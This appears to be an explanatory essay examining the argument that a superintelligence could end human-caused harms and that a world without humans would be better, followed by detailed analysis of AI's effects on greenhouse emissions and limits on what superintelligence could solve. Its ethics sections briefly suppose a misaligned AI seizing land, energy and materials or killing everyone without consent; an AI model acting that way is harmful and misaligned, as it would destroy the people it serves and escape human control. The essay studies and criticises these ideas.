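# Whether AI could end the harms humans cause, and whether a world without humans would be better

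## The argument, its steps and its terms

Human extinction is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. Existential ethics is the part of philosophy that asks whether this would be bad or wrong, and why. The field is young, because for most of Western history people thought human extinction impossible. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) gives two reasons. Most people believed in a Great Chain of Being, a complete order of creatures from which none could disappear, until Georges Cuvier and other naturalists discredited the idea in the early 1800s. Most were also Christians, who expected another world to follow the end of this one. Philosophers have explored the range of possible positions systematically only since about 2015.

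A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. People now often claim both that a superintelligence could solve problems humans have failed to solve, such as climate change, and that a world without humans might be better off anyway. Together, these claims appear to support the conclusion that an AI that ended humanity would do no great damage and might even do some good.

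### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Humans cause grave harm to one another, to other animals and to the living world. (Fact)
2. They have failed to stop, and will probably go on failing. (Fact)
3. A superintelligence could end the harm, either (a) with humans still present or (b) through their absence. (Fact)
4. A world without the harm would be better than the present one, even if it had no humans in it. (Value)

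Evidence could in principle support or undermine steps 1 to 3, although the word "grave" expresses a judgement that few people would dispute. No measurement of emissions or species loss could settle step 4.

Much of this argument is older than AI. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an argument from deep ecology, a radical strand of environmentalism, that civilisation has done immense harm to nature and will probably not stop soon, so we must allow our species to go extinct. This version goes straight from steps 1 and 2 to that obligation, without a claim like step 4 about why the resulting world would be better.

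The AI version adds step 3, which introduces a new weakness. Evidence that AI can cut emissions supports (a), the forecast in which people remain, but not (b). If (a) is possible, step 4 also leaves out a relevant option, because it compares the present world only with a harmless world without humans, and not with a harmless world that still has them. Someone can accept all four steps and rank that world above the other two. To favour human absence, the argument needs another premise, such as that (a) will fail or that human existence would be bad even without the harm. Human absence ends human harm by definition, but the case for (b) also depends on what remains, since an AI that took over the planet might seek land, energy and materials for itself.

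### Likely, better and permissible

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether an outcome is likely, whether it would be better, and whether anyone has the right to bring it about or risk it. A man can expect his cruel uncle to die soon and believe the family will be happier afterwards, yet still know that he has no right to poison him.

Some arguments slide from calling human extinction likely to calling it better. An example appears in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, The New Atlantis' review of a 2023 book by the critic Adam Kirsch about people who welcome human extinction. Kirsch finds them hard to refute, partly because humanity will die out someday whatever we do. The reviewer answers that individual people are mortal too, and we don't think that justifies suicide or homicide.

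Philosophers distinguish axiological claims, which concern how good or bad things are, from deontic claims, which concern what people ought to do. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend both kinds of claim about the far future, with a separate argument from the axiological claim to the deontic one. They need that argument because they do not assume consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. Steps 1 to 4 establish at most the axiological claim that a world without humans would be better, not the deontic claim that bringing it about is permissible.

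Probability matters when someone proposes to take a chance. Torres notes that the standard definition of risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. A very unlikely extinction can therefore still be a large risk if the loss would be vast, and whether it would be vast is a question of value.

### What a post-human world contains

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, complains that authors use "posthuman" in very different senses and suggests that the word may confuse more than it clarifies. Radical environmentalists picture a world after us in which the Earth is left to nature and nothing replaces people. Some technologists picture an Earth run by AI. Bostrom means a transformed human, with at least one general capacity (for health, thought or emotion) that greatly exceeds anything a current human could attain without new technology. He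 imagines someone who feels stronger than ever at 170 and has invented new art forms. He argues that such a change could be very good for most people now alive, which doesn't support the idea that the world would be better without them.

The four-step argument concerns a post-human world, meaning one without *Homo sapiens*, and it matters a great deal whether nature or AI takes over the planet. According to The New Atlantis's account of his book, Kirsch sees radical environmentalists and transhumanists (who want technology to carry us beyond our biological limits) as converging on the view that humanity should be on its way out. But a person who wants the forests back and a person who wants machines to spread through the galaxy would each regard the other's future as a disaster, so they support different worlds when they both support "a world without humans".

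### Narrow and broad meanings of extinction

In the narrow and ordinary sense, human extinction has happened once *Homo sapiens* has disappeared entirely and forever. Many writers on the long-term future use the term more broadly. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves and MacAskill count as human both our species and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. (A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake.) The definitions give different verdicts on the same events:

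| What happens | *Homo sapiens* only | Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Our species and descendants of comparable moral status (Greaves and MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and leave Earth to nature | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Humans turn themselves into a new species | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct, if moral status is comparable |
| AI with moral status like ours replaces humans | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct, if the AI counts as a descendant |
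| AI without moral status replaces humans | Extinct | Not extinct | Extinct |

The bottom row is the problem case for Bostrom's definition. An AI might be highly intelligent and feel nothing. If such an AI killed everyone, humanity would have survived under that definition, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

Torres, writing in Salon (2023), distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. By these definitions, replacement by AI would be terminal but not final.

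In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres calls the broad definition "sneaky", a way for people who would happily see *Homo sapiens* replaced to present themselves as opponents of extinction. That seems unfair to Greaves and MacAskill, who state their definition outright, though in a footnote. But there is still real confusion, because two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one wants our species to last and the other wants a better one to succeed it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what "humanity" means, and ties its definition to what we value in human beings. If that is right, we can't settle the definition before considering those values.

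Existential risk is a wider term than extinction risk. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, it also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, which people might survive. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years, and his estimate covers both extinction and catastrophes that people might survive.

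### Going extinct and being extinct

Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, and being extinct is the state that follows. Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction*, also by Torres, compares them to dying and being dead. Someone may fear the pain of dying but not mind the thought of no longer existing, or may fear both. Similarly, two people can agree that a pandemic that killed everyone would be bad, one because some 8 billion people would suffer and die early, and the other mainly because of all the people who would never live. Fanciullo also observes that many of us think extinction would be very bad but disagree about why.

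Torres sorts the possible answers into three families. Almost everyone agrees that if a catastrophe killed people day after day until nobody was left, each death would make things worse. The families differ on what happens to the badness of the situation when the last person dies.

On equivalence views, the badness of extinction comes entirely from the process of going extinct, because once nobody remains, there is nobody for humanity's absence to harm. Torres holds a view of this kind, with qualifications. Someone with such a view can still be horrified by the prospect of extinction, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would have the largest possible death toll, and the people living through it would not even have the comfort of knowing that humanity would go on.

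On further-loss views, the badness jumps when nobody is left alive. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that killed 99 per cent of us and one that killed everyone would be far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the death of everyone rules out all that people might have gone on to do and enjoy. Some philosophers point to losses other than happiness, such as unfinished science, art that nobody would be left to preserve, or the disappearance of the only creatures we know of that can act for moral reasons. The size of the jump depends on which of these losses count and how much.

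Pro-extinctionists believe that human extinction would be better than humanity's continued existence. Some are concerned about human suffering, others about the damage humans do to the rest of nature. "Better" here need not mean "good". The philosopher Simon Knutsson, for example, holds that an empty world is the best possible one but declines to call it good.

### Painless and voluntary childlessness

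Suppose that everyone alive freely decides to have no children, nobody dies early, and the last people are not lonely and have what they need. Humans would be extinct after about 120 years.

An equivalence theorist finds nothing bad in an extinction that harms nobody who ever lived. The philosopher Jan Narveson reached the same verdict in the 1960s, concluding that we have no obligation to keep humanity going. A further-loss theorist still considers such an extinction a tragedy, possibly an immense one. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A pro-extinctionist thinks this kind of extinction improves the world. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which Truthdig describes as an environmentalist community that Les Knight founded in the early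 1990s, calls for it.

All three start from the same facts, so better forecasts about AI or the climate would not settle their disagreement. A less tidy case might narrow it slightly. The South African philosopher David Benatar, a pro-extinctionist, thinks the last generation could be so miserable that having some children might be justified to make the decline more gradual. An equivalence theorist would also count that misery, but as part of the process of going extinct.

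### The theories behind the verdicts

According to the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. The world is therefore worse than it could have been if a good life never begins, even though nobody misses out. But if the future held more misery than happiness, total wellbeing would be higher without that future, so the total view does not automatically favour survival.

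On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. If everyone painlessly stopped having children, that would be worse for no one. Elliott Thornley, in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, puts the idea this way: other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives. He thinks every version of the view has problems.

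Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, usually because so many people could live in it. Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger thesis, that impact on the far future (roughly, everything more than a century away) is the most important feature of our actions today. Longtermists don't have to see extinction as the great loss. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper says that on a person-affecting approach extinction "would not be so bad", and that there are other ways to influence the far future.

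Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong, or always a harm, to bring new people into existence. Benatar, its best-known living defender, bases his argument on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. Anti-natalists judge the act of procreation, while pro-extinctionists judge a state of the world, and a person can hold either view without the other. For example, an environmentalist may want humans gone to protect forests without believing that being born harms the child.

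### Killing everyone

If the childlessness case is changed so that an AI kills everyone, the three families nearly agree. Equivalence theorists consider this the worst possible catastrophe. Further-loss theorists agree, and count further losses as well. Most pro-extinctionists also condemn the killing. Benatar, for example, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people choose not to have children.

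Exceptions include the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that has called for killing everyone. Torres argues in Truthdig that some advocates of AI successors hold a position compatible with the violent replacement of humanity, though members of the movement have at times denied wanting to get rid of people. If an AI killed everyone instantly and without warning, an equivalence theorist who agrees with Epicurus that death does not harm the one who dies would also struggle to say what was bad about it.

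Still, the agreement is wide enough to affect the four-step argument. A pro-extinctionist can fully accept step 4 and also want AI developers to stop, because a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) would have no particular reason to wait for people's consent.

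## What AI does to greenhouse gas emissions

Climate change is the usual example of a problem that AI might solve while people are still around, which is version (a) of step 3 in the argument. People already use AI widely, so we can check how it affects emissions now, although the boldest promises are about a future superintelligence. AI affects emissions in three main ways: data centres use electricity, AI tools can help people waste less energy, and any economic growth that AI brings will lead people to produce and consume more. The electricity use is the easiest of these to measure, but probably not the most important.

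### What data centres emit

A data centre is a building full of servers, the computers that train and run AI models and also do much other work, such as storing files and streaming video. The main source of figures is the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that analyses energy supply and demand. According to *AI and climate change*, part of the IEA's 2025 analysis, generating electricity for data centres causes around 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year, about 0.5 per cent of the 35,000 million tonnes the world emits by burning fuel.

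This figure covers everything data centres do, so it overstates AI's share, but it leaves out emissions from backup generators, making chips and constructing the buildings. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, cites an estimate by Alex de Vries-Gao that AI alone caused between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. The range is wide partly because the big technology companies don't publish how much of their energy goes to AI.

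According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which summarises the April 2026 update to the agency's outlook, data centres' electricity use rose 17 per cent in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours, and use by data centres that focus on AI rose 50 per cent. The agency expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. It expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. They could rise to 500 million tonnes, according to an IEA (2025) presentation.

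Efficiency gains haven't stopped this growth. In recent years the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 1 per cent of data centres' current electricity. But people are asking AI to generate video, reason at length and carry out long tasks on its own, and these uses can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

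Technology companies are among the largest corporate buyers of renewable energy, but buying clean power doesn't always reduce emissions. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes a company that claimed its new data centre would run entirely on carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant's output did not grow, so homes and businesses that had used its electricity had to get theirs from elsewhere on a grid where coal and gas supply nearly 60 per cent of the power. Total emissions rose, but the increase did not appear in the company's accounts.

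### How AI can cut emissions

The electricity grid is the clearest case of how AI can cut emissions. Operators must match supply to demand at every moment, but wind and sunshine vary. Operators therefore keep other power stations on standby and sometimes have to turn away wind or solar power that the grid can't use. Better forecasts from AI reduce both kinds of waste. AI can also use sensor data to work out how much power a line can safely carry at a given time, which is often more than its fixed limit. IEA analysts estimate in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, that this could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity without new lines, possibly more than the extra power data centres will need by 2030.

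DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tested forecasting the output of wind farms. Wind power is more useful to a grid when its supplier can promise in advance how much electricity it will deliver, because the grid operator then needs less standby power. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepMind found forecasting raised the economic value of the wind energy by 20 per cent. To work out how much CO2 this saved, we would need to know which standby plants ran less as a result. The saving would be large if they burned coal and close to zero if they were hydroelectric dams.

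The IEA lists applications in other sectors:

- In oil and gas production, AI can search satellite data for leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, so that companies repair them sooner.
- In cement plants, a better choice of fuels can improve energy efficiency by more than 2 per cent.
- In transport, better routes and driving habits can improve efficiency by 5 to 10 per cent.
- In buildings, well-controlled heating, ventilation and air conditioning can save around 10 per cent of the energy.

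These savings are worthwhile, but each applies to one activity in places that have the right equipment, and it is easy to credit AI with too much. In its 2025 environmental report, Google wrote that Solar API, a tool that uses aerial images to assess roofs for solar panels, would help its partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024. Running the tool emitted about 1,000 tonnes, so the savings appeared to be 6,000 times the tool's own emissions. Joshi read the footnotes and found that the 6 million tonnes were all the emissions that the panels avoided. Many of the owners would presumably have installed panels anyway, and Google's figure doesn't separate the savings the tool caused from those that would have happened without it.

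### The IEA's estimate for 2035

In its Widespread Adoption Case, the IEA assumes large-scale use of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings. The agency extrapolates the savings in documented case studies to whole sectors and estimates that CO2 emissions would be 1,400 million tonnes lower in 2035. That reduction is about 4 per cent of today's emissions from burning fuel and four times what the agency expects data centres to emit that year. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs that AI might bring.

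This is an estimate of what is possible, not a forecast. The IEA writes that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure such adoption and that the total effect in 2035 could be marginal. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the full version of the April update, explains why. Most successes so far have been individual case studies. Energy companies name a lack of digital skills as their greatest barrier, and only about 43 per cent of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, which could supply the data. In many places, regulators also let utilities earn a fixed return on what they invest in equipment, so a utility may profit more from building a new power line than from buying software that makes the line unnecessary. Better AI might make up for some of the missing skills, but it wouldn't change how regulators set utilities' returns.

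### Stern and colleagues' estimate

The economist Nicholas Stern and his co-authors, from the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq, arrive at a much larger number. They estimate that AI could reduce emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in only three sectors. (They count in CO2 equivalent, which converts methane and other gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect.)

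Their method relies on the tendency of new technologies to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. They assume that a product's position on the curve depends on how affordable, attractive and accessible it is, and they rate it on each condition using five colours from dark red to dark green, which gives 125 possible combinations. They choose weights for the three conditions that fit the situation in 2023, relying on expert opinion about which matters most in each sector. They then match each combination to a level of adoption on a curve drawn from the history of similar technologies. Finally, they judge what the ratings would be in 2035 with and without AI, and read off the difference in adoption. For electricity and cars, they also estimate gains in efficiency.

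| Sector | What AI is supposed to change | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Wind and solar plants deliver up to 20 per cent more from the same capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Substitutes taste better and, in the more ambitious scenario, cost no more than the originals | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | People share more journeys; electric cars get cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers | 0.5 to 0.6 |
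| Total | | 3.2 to 5.4 |

The model's estimate of how AI affects adoption therefore rests on a judgement about the ratings. The food estimate depends heavily on this judgement. Stern and colleagues expect substitutes to reach roughly 8 to 14 per cent of the meat and dairy market without AI, and 27 to 50 per cent in the highly ambitious scenario. At the top of their range, more than half of the total saving comes from food. People might well switch in those numbers if AI made substitutes as tasty and as cheap as meat and cheese within a decade, but the model provides no evidence that it will. The power estimate also looks generous. AI can't increase the wind, so the extra output has to come from power that grids would have turned away, or from plants that would have stood idle or run badly.

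These assumptions also explain much of the gap between the two estimates. The IEA counts only existing applications, whereas Stern and colleagues include better proteins and batteries that AI has not yet discovered.

They estimate that data centres would increase emissions by 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, and even their lowest estimate of the savings is twice the top of that range. They calculated the increase by multiplying the electricity use in three scenarios of AI's growth by an average grid's emissions per unit of electricity. They counted all of AI's activities, not only the climate-related ones. The IEA's central and high projections both fall between their low and middle scenarios, so they do not seem to have understated electricity use.

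They do leave out AI's effect on emission-intensive activities and rebound effects, the extra consumption that follows efficiency gains or growth. They acknowledge this but say some rebounds could help the climate, for example if energy saved in factories went to capturing carbon. They also think they may have underestimated the benefits, since they studied only three sectors. Outsiders can't easily test any of this because Systemiq holds the underlying data and shares them only on request.

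### The evidence behind the claims

Joshi, a clean-energy analyst, checked the evidence given for 154 written claims that AI cuts emissions. The claims came from eight prominent sources, including two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and publications by Google and Microsoft. Only 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic research, while 29 per cent cited corporate publications and 36 per cent cited nothing.

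Campaign groups commissioned the audit, and one of them, Beyond Fossil Fuels, published it. These groups have an interest in finding greenwashing, just as Microsoft and Google have an interest in finding benefits. Joshi has put the full list of claims online for anyone to check. But the audit significantly misstates an estimate by Stern and colleagues, who write that AI could bring the three sectors 36 per cent closer to an ambitious path for cutting emissions. Joshi reports this as a 36 per cent reduction in global emissions, which would be a much stronger claim.

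A claim without a citation may still be true, and Joshi accepts that some of the examples involve real, measured reductions. The audit covers only written examples, not the modelling behind the big totals, so it doesn't refute the figures of 1,400 million tonnes and 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes. It does give us reason to trust them less, because such totals often build on examples like these. In one example, the IEA stated that AI tools could avoid up to half of the material waste in construction, citing the website of a cost-estimating company that offered no evidence.

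The best-known estimate has an even weaker basis. Google has repeatedly stated that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, which would equal the annual emissions of the European Union. Joshi traced this figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". Google still used it in an April 2025 policy paper for the EU. Stern and colleagues also mention a lower estimate, 1.5 to 4 per cent, from Microsoft and the accountancy firm PwC. They point out that neither study was peer reviewed or fully disclosed its methods, and that companies that sell AI were behind both.

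### Generative AI and older machine learning

Generative AI produces text, images or video. Older forms of machine learning mostly predict or classify, for example by forecasting the wind or spotting a methane plume in a satellite image. Joshi sorted the 154 claims by type and found that only four concerned consumer generative systems such as ChatGPT. All four came from one Microsoft document, and one was that an AI assistant helps programmers write code faster. Yet generative systems use most of AI's electricity. In scenarios for 2030 that Joshi takes from the company Schneider Electric, they use six to fourteen times as much as older forms of machine learning.

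A company can't justify a huge new data centre for chatbots by pointing to the energy that a smart thermostat saves, because it could have offered the thermostat without the chatbots. This undermines a common defence of the data-centre boom. David Rolnick, a machine-learning researcher who has long worked on climate applications, makes the same complaint about the industry's sales pitch.

Joshi goes further and calls the defence that AI brings a net climate benefit "utterly implausible", because the benefits and the harms come from different technologies. But if older machine learning saved 1,400 million tonnes and generative AI emitted 350 million, AI as a whole would still have reduced emissions, although by less than it could have done. Joshi also counted claims rather than tonnes, so a single important application of generative AI could outweigh a hundred small ones. And Joshi files narrow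 generative systems, such as a program that proposes new chemical structures, under "traditional" AI, which lowers the number of claims credited to generative AI.

The technologies also overlap somewhat. According to the IEA, the transformer, the network design behind most chatbots, has improved predictions of how new materials will behave, and techniques from image generators are now useful in robotics. Researchers and grid operators have also begun to use large language models to search their data. But the specialised models that do most of the scientific work need only a small fraction of the computing power that generative AI uses. So generative AI has probably helped the climate a little, but it isn't clear that this help requires anywhere near the current number of data centres.

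### Rebound effects and growth

A rebound is direct when people use more of the thing that has become cheaper or more convenient. If chips become more efficient, AI costs less and people use more of it. If cars drive themselves, some passengers will switch from trains to cars. A rebound is indirect when savings or higher incomes lead people to consume more of other things. John Sterman, a professor at MIT, likes to ask executives what they would do with the thousands of dollars a year that an electric car could save them. They often say they would buy more things or take the family to Disney World, and the trip can cause more emissions than the car avoided.

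Sterman and Turliuk argue in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that the indirect effect is the main concern. Their framework is now part of En-ROADS, a simulator that calculates how energy use, the economy and policy affect the climate. In results MIT Sloan published in August 2026, AI's own emissions add roughly 0.1°C of warming by 2100, and making AI four times as efficient hardly changes the outcome. But if AI eventually raised world economic output by 25 per cent, expected warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3 to 3.6°C.

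The 25 per cent is an assumption, and the result holds only without new climate policy. The IEA considered a smaller boost at an earlier date. Using OECD modelling, it assumed that AI would raise output by 1.3 to 3.8 per cent in 2035, and found that energy demand would rise by 0.9 to 2.6 per cent. Demand would rise less than output because most of the gains would go to office work in rich countries, which needs relatively little extra energy.

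These findings are compatible. In both of the IEA's cases, energy demand rises by about 0.7 per cent for each extra 1 per cent of output. If that ratio held for a 25 per cent boost in output, demand would rise by about 17 per cent. At today's emissions per unit of energy, this would add roughly 6 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, more than the top of Stern and colleagues' range. The comparison is crude because such a boost might take decades, and AI's savings could also have grown by then.

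AI might invent much better clean technology, but Sterman and Turliuk object that most AI isn't working on the climate, and that inventions take years to get from the laboratory to worldwide use. Meanwhile, AI's emissions build up a "carbon debt", and even if later inventions offset it, the sea wouldn't fall back to its old level. They add that the fossil fuel industry also uses AI, to find and extract oil and gas more cheaply. In *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, Walsh describes a test in which Sterman assumed that AI had halved the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster, but it displaced renewables as well as coal and gas, and the benefit to the climate was negligible. That test covered only one technology in one model, and an invention that made fossil fuels uncompetitive everywhere could have a much larger effect.

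### Adding it up for 2035

The IEA warns that its estimates of these effects differ too much in scope and certainty to combine into one net figure. A rough sum is still useful for showing which assumptions determine the result.

Charge all 350 million tonnes from data centres to AI. Suppose that growth raises energy demand by either 0.9 or 2.6 per cent and that emissions rise in proportion from today's 35,000 million tonnes, which adds 315 or 910 million. Then subtract whatever share of the possible 1,400 million tonnes of savings people actually achieve. If *G* is the extra emissions from growth and *a* is the share achieved, the net effect in millions of tonnes is

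$$350 + G - 1400a$$

| Share of savings achieved | No extra growth | Lower growth | Higher growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | +210 | +525 | +1,120 |
| 50 per cent | −350 | −35 | +560 |
| 100 per cent | −1,050 | −735 | −140 |

Without extra growth, AI would reduce emissions if people achieved more than a quarter of the possible savings. With lower growth they would need just under half, and with higher growth 90 per cent. With higher growth, a direct rebound that cancelled a tenth of the savings would therefore leave no net reduction, even if everyone adopted the tools. If the possible savings were 3,200 million tonnes, the lowest estimate by Stern and colleagues, achieving about 40 per cent of them would be enough even with higher growth.

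Climate policy can also determine whether AI raises or lowers emissions, depending on which energy the policy makes cleaner. In the case with half the savings and higher growth, emissions rise by 560 million tonnes. If governments halved the carbon intensity of all energy, the increase would shrink to 280 million tonnes, because the emissions AI adds and the emissions it avoids would both halve. If they halved the carbon intensity of only the new supply, while AI's savings still displaced today's fossil fuels, AI would add 630 million tonnes and avoid 700 million, slightly reducing emissions overall.

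Policy can also affect how many people adopt the tools. A carbon price, for example, makes saving energy more profitable and discourages people from spending the savings on more fossil fuel. Sterman thinks strong measures of this kind could still keep warming below 2°C while AI transforms the economy, though the transformation would make this harder. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology matter much more for energy demand than any growth from AI.

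This is a problem for anyone who hopes the AI we have will make up for human failure. Today's AI reduces emissions substantially only if people install it widely and governments restrain the growth in fossil fuel use that may come with it. Since people will probably go on failing to stop the harm they cause, according to step 2, we have little reason to expect either.

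## Whether a superintelligence could solve problems that politics has not

Some technologists expect far more from a superintelligence than from the AI we have. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, looks forward to "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy". The triumphs he predicts include "fixing the climate" and establishing a space colony. Elsayed-Ali (2025) cites the essay as an example of Silicon Valley's wild optimism.

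A month later an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's energy demand and still keep pace with its climate goals. According to ITPro, Schmidt answered that we would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". "The problem" may be climate change, or only AI's demand for electricity. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. That's a reason for caution, but not for leaving his argument unanswered. Schmidt assumes something close to step 2, that people will go on failing. But if people aren't organised enough to cut emissions with the tools they have, it isn't obvious that they would be organised enough to use better ones.

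In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects it to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat. He thinks tackling climate change would then be "far less costly and disruptive", and many of the objections to it would no longer apply. He adds that technology isn't the only thing holding back progress.

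In January 2026, Amodei recalled the hopes of his earlier essay in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but called it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for such power. In February, Altman told a summit in India that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*.

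A superintelligence might solve the climate problem by inventing new technology, helping governments coordinate, or ruling. How much each would help depends on why people haven't already solved it.

### Why 100 countries might all do nothing

A stable climate is a public good, so everyone benefits from it whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose the world consists of 100 equal countries. Each can make one cut in its emissions, which costs it 10 and brings a benefit of 0.5 to every country, including itself. Each cut therefore brings the world a total benefit of 50. If all 100 countries make their cuts, each pays 10, receives 50 and ends up 40 better off.

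But a country that acts alone pays 10 and receives 0.5. The incentive to hold back is just as strong when others act:

| Number of other countries that cut | Result for a country that doesn't cut | Result for a country that cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9.5 |
| 20 | +10 | +0.5 |
| 99 | +49.5 | +40 |

In every row, a country's payoff is 9.5 higher if it leaves the cutting to others. If each government considers only its own country's payoff, none cuts, although all of them would prefer that everyone did. A hundred well-informed, brilliant governments with the same incentives would also fail to act.

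Real countries aren't equal, and a country that received more than a fifth of the world's benefit would gain by acting alone. Governments also care about more than their own gain. The example leaves out both facts, but it isolates a difficulty that better information about the climate can't remove.

### Invention

In the example, a country has reason to act alone only once the cut costs less than 0.5, so invention has to reduce the cost by more than 95 per cent. A fairly modest improvement in the technology can achieve this, because the relevant cost is the extra cost of the clean technology compared with whatever it replaces. Suppose that a coal plant costs 100 and that a solar farm with batteries, which does the same job, costs 110, so the extra cost is 10. If the solar farm gets 9 per cent cheaper, it costs 100.1, the extra cost falls to 0.1, and every country has its own reason to build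 one without a treaty. This is the best case for Amodei's claim that cheaper technology would make objections moot.

Amodei's main argument that greater intelligence could deliver such improvements quickly comes from biology. A tiny number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make most of the major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. The same may be true of some energy research, for example if a known compound would make a good battery material but nobody has noticed.

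There is some recent evidence that AI can do original science. Altman said in February 2026 that an OpenAI model had solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics with no previously published proofs. He also said that AI models had independently produced new results in theoretical physics. Both claims come from a company that makes such models. Even if they are right, mathematics is an easy case in one respect, because a mathematician can check a proof without building anything. An engineer who wants to know how a battery ages has to make one and wear it out.

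Amodei himself rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in days. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do, and each has a counterpart in energy:

| Limit | Amodei's illustration | A counterpart in energy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on animals can take months | Engineers must test a new reactor before they build hundreds |
| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between theories without more data from accelerators | Geologists must drill to learn whether a rock formation will hold CO2 |
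| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead | Nobody can forecast the wind at one turbine months in advance |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power | Residents can block a power line |
| Physical laws | "Pudding does not unstir" | Separating CO2 from air takes energy |

He thinks intelligence will eventually get around most of these limits, but never the laws of physics. Nielsen (2024) reaches a similar view in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* Science depends on observations, some of which take a long time. Robots could gather data much faster than people, and a superintelligence would probably speed up science greatly, but new bottlenecks would appear as old ones disappeared.

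Carbon removal shows how a physical law sets a limit. CO2 makes up only about 0.0425 per cent of the air, and to extract a small amount of a gas from a mixture anyone needs at least

$$W_{\min} \approx RT\ln\frac{1}{x}$$

of work for each mole of gas, where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *x* the gas's share of the mixture. At 25°C this comes to about 19 kilojoules a mole, or 120 kilowatt-hours for each tonne of CO2. To remove the 35,000 million tonnes that the world emits each year by burning fuel, a perfect machine would need some 4,200 terawatt-hours, nearly nine times what all data centres used in 2025. Any real machine would need more. A superintelligence could design a better machine, but somebody would still have to build the power stations to run it.

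A solar farm can pay for itself once it's cheap enough, because it sells electricity. Removing CO2 that is already in the air also lacks this advantage, since it replaces nothing and produces almost nothing that anyone wants to buy, apart from some CO2 for fizzy drinks, which soon escapes again. The whole cost of removal in the example is therefore extra. If invention brought it down from 10 to 2, a country that acted alone would still lose 1.5. Below 0.5, a government would have a reason to act, but a private company still wouldn't unless someone paid it, because its own share of the benefit would be close to zero. Even after an excellent invention, governments would still argue about the bill, although it would be smaller.

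### Whether the inventions would come in time

An invention also has to spread, and MIT Sloan lists raising capital as one cause of delay. An AI could write the business plan in seconds, but investors would still want to see a working plant before they funded many more.

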